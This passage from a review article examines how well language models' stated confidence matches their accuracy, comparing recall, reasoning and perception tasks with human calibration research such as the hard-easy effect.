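| The same 17, corrected for linear dependency | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| The same 17, with both corrections | 0.20 | 0.80 |

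The final slope has a margin of error of 0.27 either way, so it may be zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that each correction rests on assumptions whose errors may add up. I put more weight on the single corrections, each of which removes about a third of the effect on its own.

They also argue against reading the effect as biased thinking. One popular explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memory for evidence for the answer they have chosen. To explain underconfidence on easy questions too, people would have to start searching for contrary evidence once their accuracy passed about 75%.

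Harvey (1997) objected to the statistical explanation, arguing that those who treat overconfidence as regression seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some force for anyone who has to act on a stated figure. If a person says 90% and is right 82.5% of the time, the figure is too high for the listener, whether bias or random error caused it.

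In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle worked out mathematically when the effect must appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. So finding the effect in a language model is poor evidence that the model forms its confidence the way people do.

Difficulty can't account for one result in the review by Juslin and colleagues. They took the random sets of questions with accuracy below 70% and matched each with selected sets of the same accuracy. Both groups of sets averaged 65% right. People were 10 points overconfident on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones, with a margin of error of 2 points on each figure. So the way researchers chose the questions affected overconfidence even at equal accuracy. Difficulty could still explain a difference between perception and knowledge unless that difference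 also remains at equal accuracy.

### What people expect before they start

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, reached the same line by another route. On their account, a person expects some score m before taking a quiz. Answering the questions then gives them a feeling, y, about how well they did, which is right on average but noisy. Their best estimate lies between the two:

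estimated score = a × m + (1 − a) × y.

The weight a is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the scores the person thought possible. (The paper prints a slightly different formula, in which a doesn't fall to zero when the feeling is exact, though Moore and Healy's argument requires it to.) Since y equals the true score on average, this is the earlier line with b = 1 − a. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for the noise and 3 for the possible scores, a is 0.2. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 and reasons sensibly from this imperfect information will then, on average, estimate 8.2 after scoring 9 and 1.8 after scoring 1.

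To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, with six quizzes at each of three difficulty levels. Before each quiz, and again after answering but before seeing the correct answers, participants estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores. Moore and Healy paid them more for accurate predictions. Before taking each quiz, participants expected a score of 5.36 out of ten on average.

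| Quizzes | Mean score | Mean estimate after answering | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Between the hard and easy quizzes, b is about 0.88, so these people followed their performance closely. They saw their true score after every quiz, yet their errors showed no steady decline over the 18 rounds. The theory is less accurate about where estimates and scores agree. It predicts agreement at the expected score of 5.36, but a line through the results for individual quizzes puts it nearer 7. Moore and Healy suggest people had better information on the easy quizzes, since it is easier to be sure of the capital of the United States than of the best-selling album of all time.

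Moore and Healy's theory also suggests why confidence might differ between perception and knowledge tasks at equal accuracy. They point out that none of the studies comparing the two had measured how well people expected to do. If people expect to be worse at comparing weights than they are, m will be lower for that task, and they will be underconfident even if the same process produces their confidence in both kinds of task. The difference between tasks would then be real, but it would reflect people's expectations more than their senses.

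### Eleven models and six question sets

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Five of the models are marketed as reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3). The other six, which Michael and colleagues call chat models, include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All the models stated their confidence, and on every question set but one they wrote some reasoning first. On multiple-choice questions they gave a probability for each option, and the probability of the chosen option counted as their confidence.

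Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but results differed greatly between sets. The table averages the published results for the 11 models on the four sets with ordinary questions and answers.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Recall: science questions, four options | 96 | 91 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading: questions about a passage | 94 | 82 | −12 |
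| BoolQ | Recall: true-or-false trivia | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Reasoning: logic puzzles, five options | 59 | 84 | +25 |

The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, which test reasoning, and on BoolQ, which tests recall. They were underconfident on SciQ, which also tests recall. This is evidence against the idea that models are underconfident when they recall and overconfident when they reason. Their confidence was nearly the same on the two recall sets, but their accuracy differed by 14 points.

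The LSAT average also combines two very different groups of models. The large overconfidence comes entirely from seven models, which got between 29% and 45% of the puzzles right with mean confidence between 64% and 90%. The other four got at least 95% right. The groups don't match how the models are marketed, since both Claude Sonnet models were among the seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "chat" model, was among the four. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles.

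Their result for a fifth set, HaluEval, needs separate treatment because the models judged answers they were given instead of producing their own. They saw a short passage, a question and an answer that the prompt described as theirs, and gave the probability that the answer was correct. About half the answers were deliberately false. Michael and colleagues subtracted the share of true answers, 52.12%, from mean confidence.

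This measure differs from the one used on the other sets. A model would score zero if it gave 0% to every false answer and 100% to every true one, but also if it gave 52% to every answer. Claude Sonnet 4, with a mean of 95.68%, accepted nearly all the answers it saw, true and false. This tendency to accept statements is a serious fault, but comparing it with overconfidence elsewhere would require counting a figure of 5% as 95% confidence that the answer is false, then checking how often that verdict was right.

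### Changing the difficulty and nothing else

Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which keeps the task the same throughout. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25, and asks the model to predict the age at which he will die and state how confident it is that the prediction is within 5 years. Other questions use a range of 1, 10 or 20 years. A narrower range makes the question harder, and this is apparent from the question itself.

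No single man's death settles whether such an answer was right, so Michael and colleagues used official US life tables to calculate its true probability of success. For a guess g and a range of r years,

probability of success = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from g − r to g + r.

S(i) is the chance that the person reaches age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and most of the models came within a few points of that.

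With a range of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were about 25 points overconfident. With a range of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were about 12 points underconfident. A line through these two points has a slope of 0.56 and crosses the line of perfect calibration near 66%. Making the same kind of task harder is therefore enough to turn the models' underconfidence into overconfidence.

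Models varied widely around the average. For each one, Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable probability. This coefficient is roughly 1 − b if a model's guesses are near the best. It averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, which corresponds to a b of about 0.83 and 0.27. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest coefficient, 0.053, and Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, 0.996, which means Haiku's confidence hardly changed between a range of 1 year and a range of 20.

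Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. LifeEval is partly a recall task with some arithmetic for a model that has memorized the tables, and an estimation task for the others.

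When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no such evidence, the average coefficients were 0.197 and 0.728, barely different from before. But that left fewer than 50 answers each from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 provide better evidence for the reasoning models, with 692 and 483 answers remaining and coefficients of 0.177 and 0.264.

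### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

A year earlier, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had compared models with Moore and Healy's participants in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. Their main models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, date from the first half of 2024. The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and required a mix of recall and reasoning.

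They found the hard-easy effect, but the models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. For example, the mean confidence of Llama 3.2 90B, one of several further models they tested, fell only from 92.4% on high-school physics to 83.2% on expert physics, while its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 40.0%. This gives a b of about 0.36, compared with 0.88 for Moore and Healy's participants.

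On open questions that test recall, GPT-4o was more confident on the harder set. It got 74% of 100 questions from a set called NQ-open right, with a mean confidence of 77%. On 100 questions from the harder SimpleQA, it got 31% right, with a mean confidence of 87%.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the tasks differed. On Moore and Healy's hardest quizzes, people got fewer than one in ten answers right, which suggests that they had to supply the answers themselves and often knew that they had none. A model choosing among four options can always pick one. On the two-choice questions that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, people's confidence was much less responsive, with a b of 0.28 for selected questions, about the same as for the chat models on LifeEval. Whether models are less sensitive than people therefore depends heavily on which human experiment they are compared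 with.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) also finds weak sensitivity in a reasoning task. In this field experiment, language models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They recognised the very hardest problems as hard, but their ratings of the other problems barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring did the most harm on problems the model had rated easy.

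### Confidence without an answer, and confidence in character

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so they separated the two in a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. In one prompt, the model answers ten questions. In another, it estimates how many of the same ten it could answer correctly, without answering any.

Compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together, this reduced the average calibration error (ECE) across the nine combinations of subject and level from 23.2 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 27.0 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B. (The published table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, as its individual entries show.) When Claude answered the ten questions and then estimated its total, its average ECE was 38.7, so estimating a total doesn't explain its improvement.

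The improvement came mainly on hard questions. On expert physics, Claude's ECE fell from 55.6 to 16.7, but on college biology, where Claude got nearly 90% right, its ECE rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues say the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. Claude's and Llama's confidence stayed fairly flat across difficulty levels, so the method seems mostly to have lowered m. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty (a higher b).

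In GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA, the large overconfidence disappeared, but the size of the remaining error is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. Accuracy is 36%, mean confidence is 25% and ECE is 6 points, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, which is 11 points here.

The same researchers then asked the models to take on a persona, such as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the models estimated higher scores for the expert and lower ones for the layman. Claude's and Llama's estimates also changed with the persona's sex, race and age. They were lower for a woman than for a man, though accuracy again changed little. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less.

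The prompt's wording partly explains the expert and layman results, since the question was how many questions such a person could answer, and a real expert would answer more. But the estimate was wrong as a forecast of the model's own score in that role. A few words in the prompt can therefore change m without changing accuracy, so a difference in confidence between two tasks means little if the prompts also differ.

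### Comparing tasks at equal accuracy

Michael and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. Four of their models got between 94% and 99% right on the logic puzzles, science questions and reading questions alike. If only difficulty mattered, each model's overconfidence should be about the same on all three.

| Model | Logic puzzles (points) | Science recall (points) | Reading (points) |
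|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | −2.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.0 | −3.2 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +4.4 | −4.2 | −7.2 |
| o3 | −15.0 | −15.4 | −22.1 |

All four were most underconfident about reading, by 7 to 12 points more than about logic. Something besides accuracy affected their confidence. Perhaps they were less sure about reading because the best interpretation of a passage is open to argument, while a logic puzzle has an answer one can check. But accuracy this close to 100% leaves almost no room for overconfidence, and with 86 puzzles a single error changes accuracy by more than a point. Also, none of the three tasks tests perception.

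On BoolQ, six models had similar accuracy on the same questions, between 84% and 86.1%, but their mean confidence ranged from 83% for o3 to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one model's confidence about pictures were compared with another's about facts, a large difference could therefore come entirely from the choice of models.

A fair test has to give the same model both kinds of task, with the same wording, confidence scale, number of options and opportunity to write out its reasoning. The questions for both kinds of task should be random samples, or at least be selected by the same method. Accuracy should be well above chance and well below 100%, and the researcher should measure it on different questions from those used to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.

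Matching at a single level of accuracy would still show only one point on each line. Varying difficulty within each kind of task, as LifeEval does, would be better. A researcher could lower the contrast of an image or ask about more obscure facts, then estimate m and b separately for seeing, recalling and reasoning, and check whether the lines differ.

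## Are language models better calibrated when they recall a fact than when they reason?

Kale's October 2026 experiment meets several of the conditions for a fair test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered all 1,650 trivia questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, with the same prompts throughout. They gave their confidence as a percentage before each attempt, when told not to solve the problem yet, and again afterwards.

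Kale calls the first figure a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgement of learning". In psychology, a judgement of learning is a prediction, made while studying, of whether one will remember the material later. Psychologists call the confidence Kale measured after each answer retrospective confidence, and most of the human studies measured it too.

| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
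|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia (recall) | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics (reasoning) | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic (reasoning) | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia (recall) | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics (reasoning) | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic (reasoning) | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

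Both models had their smallest calibration error on trivia, though for Sonnet 4.6 the difference between trivia and mathematics after answering was within the margin of error. Sonnet 4.6 became worse calibrated on logic puzzles after working through them.

On average, the models' confidence percentages were closer to the truth on trivia than on mathematics, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The percentages GPT-5.4 gave after answering separated right from wrong answers clearly better on mathematics than on trivia. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same tendency, but its margins of error overlap.

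The model's wrong answers show a similar pattern. Kale had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Confidence was highest when the model had made up a fact or misused a theorem, averaging 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. It was lowest when the reasoning was flawed but the model had not made anything up.

### Were the trivia questions easier?

Kale doesn't report accuracy for each task, which makes the calibration figures hard to interpret. A model that always gives 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it will look better calibrated on whichever task it answers more accurately.

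The Brier score, which Kale does report, allows a rough estimate. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model gave the same confidence to every answer, then

Brier score = ECE² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

For GPT-5.4's confidence after answering, the trivia scores (a Brier score of 0.203 and an ECE of 0.194) imply an accuracy of about 79%, while the mathematics and logic scores imply 64% or less. For Sonnet 4.6, the estimates are about 88% on trivia, 85% on mathematics and 37% on logic. These estimates assume constant confidence within each task, and the models did vary theirs, so they could be quite inaccurate. But the tasks with lower estimated accuracy also have larger calibration errors, so difficulty could explain most of the calibration gap between recall and reasoning.

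Kale also limited each reply to 450 tokens, a few hundred words. That is plenty for a trivia answer but may have cut off some longer solutions. An unfinished solution counts as wrong and is easy to recognise, so the limit could have lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks while raising AUROC.

The models were much worse calibrated when recalling more obscure facts. Native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events reported in Marathi news outlets. For confidence given before answering, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.421 on these questions, compared with 0.195 on English trivia, and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.378, compared with 0.071. Translating the trivia into Marathi changed both models' ECE only slightly, so the language wasn't the main cause. Kale warns that being local wasn't the only difference between the local questions and the translated ones.

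The calibration ranking reversed when Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used recall questions that were harder than the reasoning ones. In *Thinking Out Loud*, they tested an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on six question sets. Two of the sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA, ask for facts, though some FreshQA questions rest on a false premise. The other four require reasoning, often on top of specialist knowledge.

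| Question set | Task | V3 accuracy (%) | V3 ECE | R1 accuracy (%) | R1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall | 21.4 | 0.515 | 29.7 | 0.324 |
| FreshQA | Recall | 52.4 | 0.356 | 53.5 | 0.299 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 23.0 | 0.570 | 68.0 | 0.136 |
| SuperGPQA | Science and other subjects | 39.3 | 0.427 | 60.3 | 0.160 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 48.5 | 0.354 | 68.7 | 0.082 |
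| LiveBench | Logic puzzles | 50.0 | 0.389 | 89.3 | 0.081 |

DeepSeek-V3 got about half the questions right on FreshQA, GPQA-Diamond and LiveBench, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly the same on all three. On SimpleQA and AIME, where it got just over a fifth right, its ECE was also similar. These comparisons are slightly inexact because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions the model attempted, and it declined some of the factual ones.

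The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 may be better calibrated when it reasons than when it recalls, the opposite of what Kale's table suggests. Its ECE was 0.299 on FreshQA and 0.160 on SuperGPQA, while its accuracy was only 7 points lower on FreshQA. If its average confidence had been the same on both, the lower accuracy would explain about half of the difference in ECE.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some closer matches in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of several sets, including TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which test open recall, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions that mix knowledge with reasoning. The table pairs their results for two ordinary models with 32 billion parameters.

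| Model | Recall set | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Reasoning set | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | TriviaQA | 81.4 | 0.084 | MMLU-Pro, maths | 80.2 | 0.067 |
| GLM-4 | NonambigQA | 64.0 | 0.246 | MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 63.7 | 0.250 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | NonambigQA | 51.1 | 0.302 | MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 49.8 | 0.285 |

When language models are equally accurate at recall and reasoning, their calibration error is almost equal too. However, the question formats differ, which matters because a list of options can itself affect confidence. According to Yoon and colleagues, ordinary models tended to report 95% confidence when their answer was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one.

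Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions and found that the models were generally better calibrated on the sets where they were more accurate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across the sets was −1, to the reported precision. The correlation was almost as strong for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.69). The paper's introduction describes reasoning models as well calibrated on "knowledge-retrieval tasks", yet SimpleQA, which tests only recall, was among the sets with poor calibration.

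These results suggest that ordinary models are not, in general, much better calibrated when they recall a fact than when they reason. Kale's models were probably better calibrated on trivia because they knew most of the answers, and the science questions that Michael and colleagues used were likewise easier than their logic puzzles.

### What writing out the reasoning does to confidence

A model can also reason before answering a question that needs only a stored fact. A long chain of thought rarely supplies a fact the model lacks, so accuracy changes little, and any change in calibration must come mostly from a change in confidence.

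Yoon and colleagues used this to compare six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models. Each model worked through the question, assessed its answer, and chose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every set, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

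On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, got 73% of questions right, and its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 72%. The reasoning model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 compared with 0.129. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. The reasoning model's confidence varied more, though it was still rarely below 50%.

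To find out when calibration improved, Yoon and colleagues stopped the models after each tenth of their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their reasoning grew longer. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and some got worse.

Another model, GPT-4.1, then edited R1-Distill's reasoning before R1-Distill gave its final answer and confidence. The original reasoning often includes a second possible answer, doubts about the first, and backtracking. The table gives the effect of removing different parts.

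| What R1-Distill's reasoning contained | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| No explicit assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| No hedging phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 | 0.359 |

When the alternatives and second thoughts were removed from the reasoning, calibration was hardly better than with no reasoning. The explicit assessment of confidence made little difference. One explanation is that the model treats its own text as evidence, so it states lower confidence after weighing two possible answers than after going straight to a conclusion. Removing the hedges left the model overconfident but raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.782 to 0.837, because it then mostly stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and these two figures separated right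 answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Ordinary models can do the same when given examples to follow. With three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose only from 60% to 62%.

Zeng and colleagues seem to contradict this. On their factual questions, small reasoning models were mostly worse calibrated than ordinary ones, and only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better. Both teams tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but a separate test by Yoon and colleagues explains part of the disagreement. When models wrote their own probability instead of choosing a range, most of the benefit disappeared.

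| Source | Recall set | How the model gave its confidence | Ordinary model, ECE | Reasoning model, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA | Ten ranges | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA | Its own number | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | Ten ranges | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | Its own number | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| Zeng and colleagues | FreshQA | Its own number | 0.438 | 0.483 |
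| Zeng and colleagues | SimpleQA | Its own number | 0.623 | 0.702 |

In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning model still had the higher AUROC even when it wrote its own confidence number (0.770 against 0.672 on NonambigQA). Long reasoning seems to improve how a model ranks its answers from least to most certain more reliably than it improves the percentages themselves.

The two teams also treated refusals differently. Zeng and colleagues allowed "not attempted" as a response and excluded those questions from the ECE. Across the two factual sets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning model, R1-Distill, left 76. On the questions that only R1-Distill attempted, it got 3.7% right, with an ECE of 0.717. On the questions that both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same and the gap in ECE was smaller, at 0.591 for the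 ordinary model and 0.640 for R1-Distill. Much of R1-Distill's disadvantage therefore came from attempting questions that it rarely got right and that the ordinary model declined.

### Does more thinking help?

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so they could vary the amount of reasoning without comparing models with different training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

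They also looked at questions a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these is zero by definition, so ECE equals average confidence. More reasoning raised average confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yoon and colleagues' results, because the two teams started from different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved when models went from no reasoning to their usual amount, and that the improvement depended on considering alternatives. When they made models continue past their usual stopping point by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve. Mei and colleagues started with models that were already reasoning. An initial search for other answers may expose doubts about a half-remembered fact, while further thinking may mostly add arguments for the answer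 already chosen. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

Calibration depends on the instruction a model is given as well as the length of its reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave a model's written reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. With a neutral instruction, average calibration across the models got slightly worse.

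*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the most negative conclusion about long reasoning, but it studied a different kind of confidence. Models were given statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked whether the experts had labelled each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget increased from zero to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. The same happened with expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer.

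A model that guesses "very high" here is judging how settled a scientific claim is, and it may be unsure whether that guess matches the label. Lacombe and colleagues found that moderate extra thinking could hurt accuracy, which rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens. But since the models never stated how sure they were of their own answers, the experiment doesn't measure calibration in the sense used for the other studies.

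### Recognising a name

In Kale's results, seeing the answer barely changed calibration on trivia, but on mathematics it raised Sonnet 4.6's AUROC from 0.500 to 0.791. Research on the internal workings of language models suggests a possible reason, which is that a model asked about a person or place may have a signal for whether the name is familiar before it answers.

Researchers found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept, and traced how these affected the first word of its answer. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something. If the question names someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that group, and Haiku replies that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger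 the suppression, so Haiku apologises and declines to answer.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random, and sometimes chose chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, its answer sometimes included words suggesting uncertainty. Another team found similar signals for known and unknown entities in a base model, one trained only to predict text. By strengthening these signals, they could make the chat version refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it didn't. Chat training therefore seems to reuse a signal that the base model already had.

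A model can recognize a name without being able to answer a question about it. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he hadn't written. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and suppressing them could make Haiku decline to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, Haiku answered that it couldn't name a paper.

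A signal like this would explain why models are often confident when they make up facts about familiar subjects, and why they are already confident before answering. It resembles one of the cues listed by Gigerenzer and colleagues, whether a person has heard of a city. Recognition doesn't indicate whether a model can solve a logic puzzle, because the model can recognise every word in the puzzle and still be unable to solve it.

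The link to stated confidence is still a conjecture, because the experiments on Haiku changed whether it answered but didn't measure the confidence percentage it would have given. The signal is also only part of the mechanism. Switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the other effects required unusually strong interventions.

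### Guessing or declining to answer

Results for the newest models mostly concern this choice between answering and declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and models can decline to answer. It has 3,000 open questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The independent testing firm calls its main measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

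hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November 2026, the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

These figures measure willingness to answer. A model that answers every question, says it is 30% sure each time, and gets 30% right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, regardless of how confident it would have said it was. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

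Willingness to answer can also change greatly while knowledge changes little. With the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% at maximum effort, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported "a modest increase in accuracy". That result predates version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero. A model with probability p of being right then earns 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. If wrong answers also score zero, it should always guess. Two models with equally accurate confidence could therefore have very different hallucination rates if they use different thresholds for answering.

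Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon was less accurate but had a higher net score, 54, because it left more questions unanswered. Its net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

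## Are multimodal models underconfident about what they see?

Most vision-language models are overconfident about pictures too. The comparisons of recall and reasoning couldn't test this because they used text alone. When a model looks underconfident about pictures, it's usually because the pictures were easy or the researchers' measure of confidence didn't estimate the chance of being right.

### Sketches and trivia

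*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing people and models on both kinds of task. In one study, 164 people played a game like Pictionary. Five amateur artists had spent 20 seconds on each drawing, and players had 15 seconds to say what it showed. After five practice drawings with feedback, players predicted how many of the next 20 they would name correctly, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the game 30 times. Naming a sketch is a perceptual task, though it also requires remembering the name of what is drawn.

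In another study, 110 people answered 22 two-choice trivia questions, and four chatbots each answered the set 100 times. One question asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Hardly anyone remembers that number, so people have to infer the answer from general knowledge, as they would when judging which of two cities is larger.

| Task | Who answered | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Overconfidence after (points) |
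|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | +2 |
| 20 sketches | GPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | +18 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | +67 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | −8 |
| 22 trivia questions | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | +15 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | +30 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | −5 |
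| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | +2 |

The people reversed the classic pattern: they were slightly overconfident about what they saw and underconfident about general knowledge. But their underconfidence on the trivia is doubtful. They estimated that they got 9.7 answers right, fewer than the 11 expected from guessing. However, they had also rated their confidence in each answer on a scale that started at 50%, and they got 52% right, so by those ratings they were at most 2 points underconfident and possibly overconfident. In a further study with 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university, people overestimated their score by 4 points.

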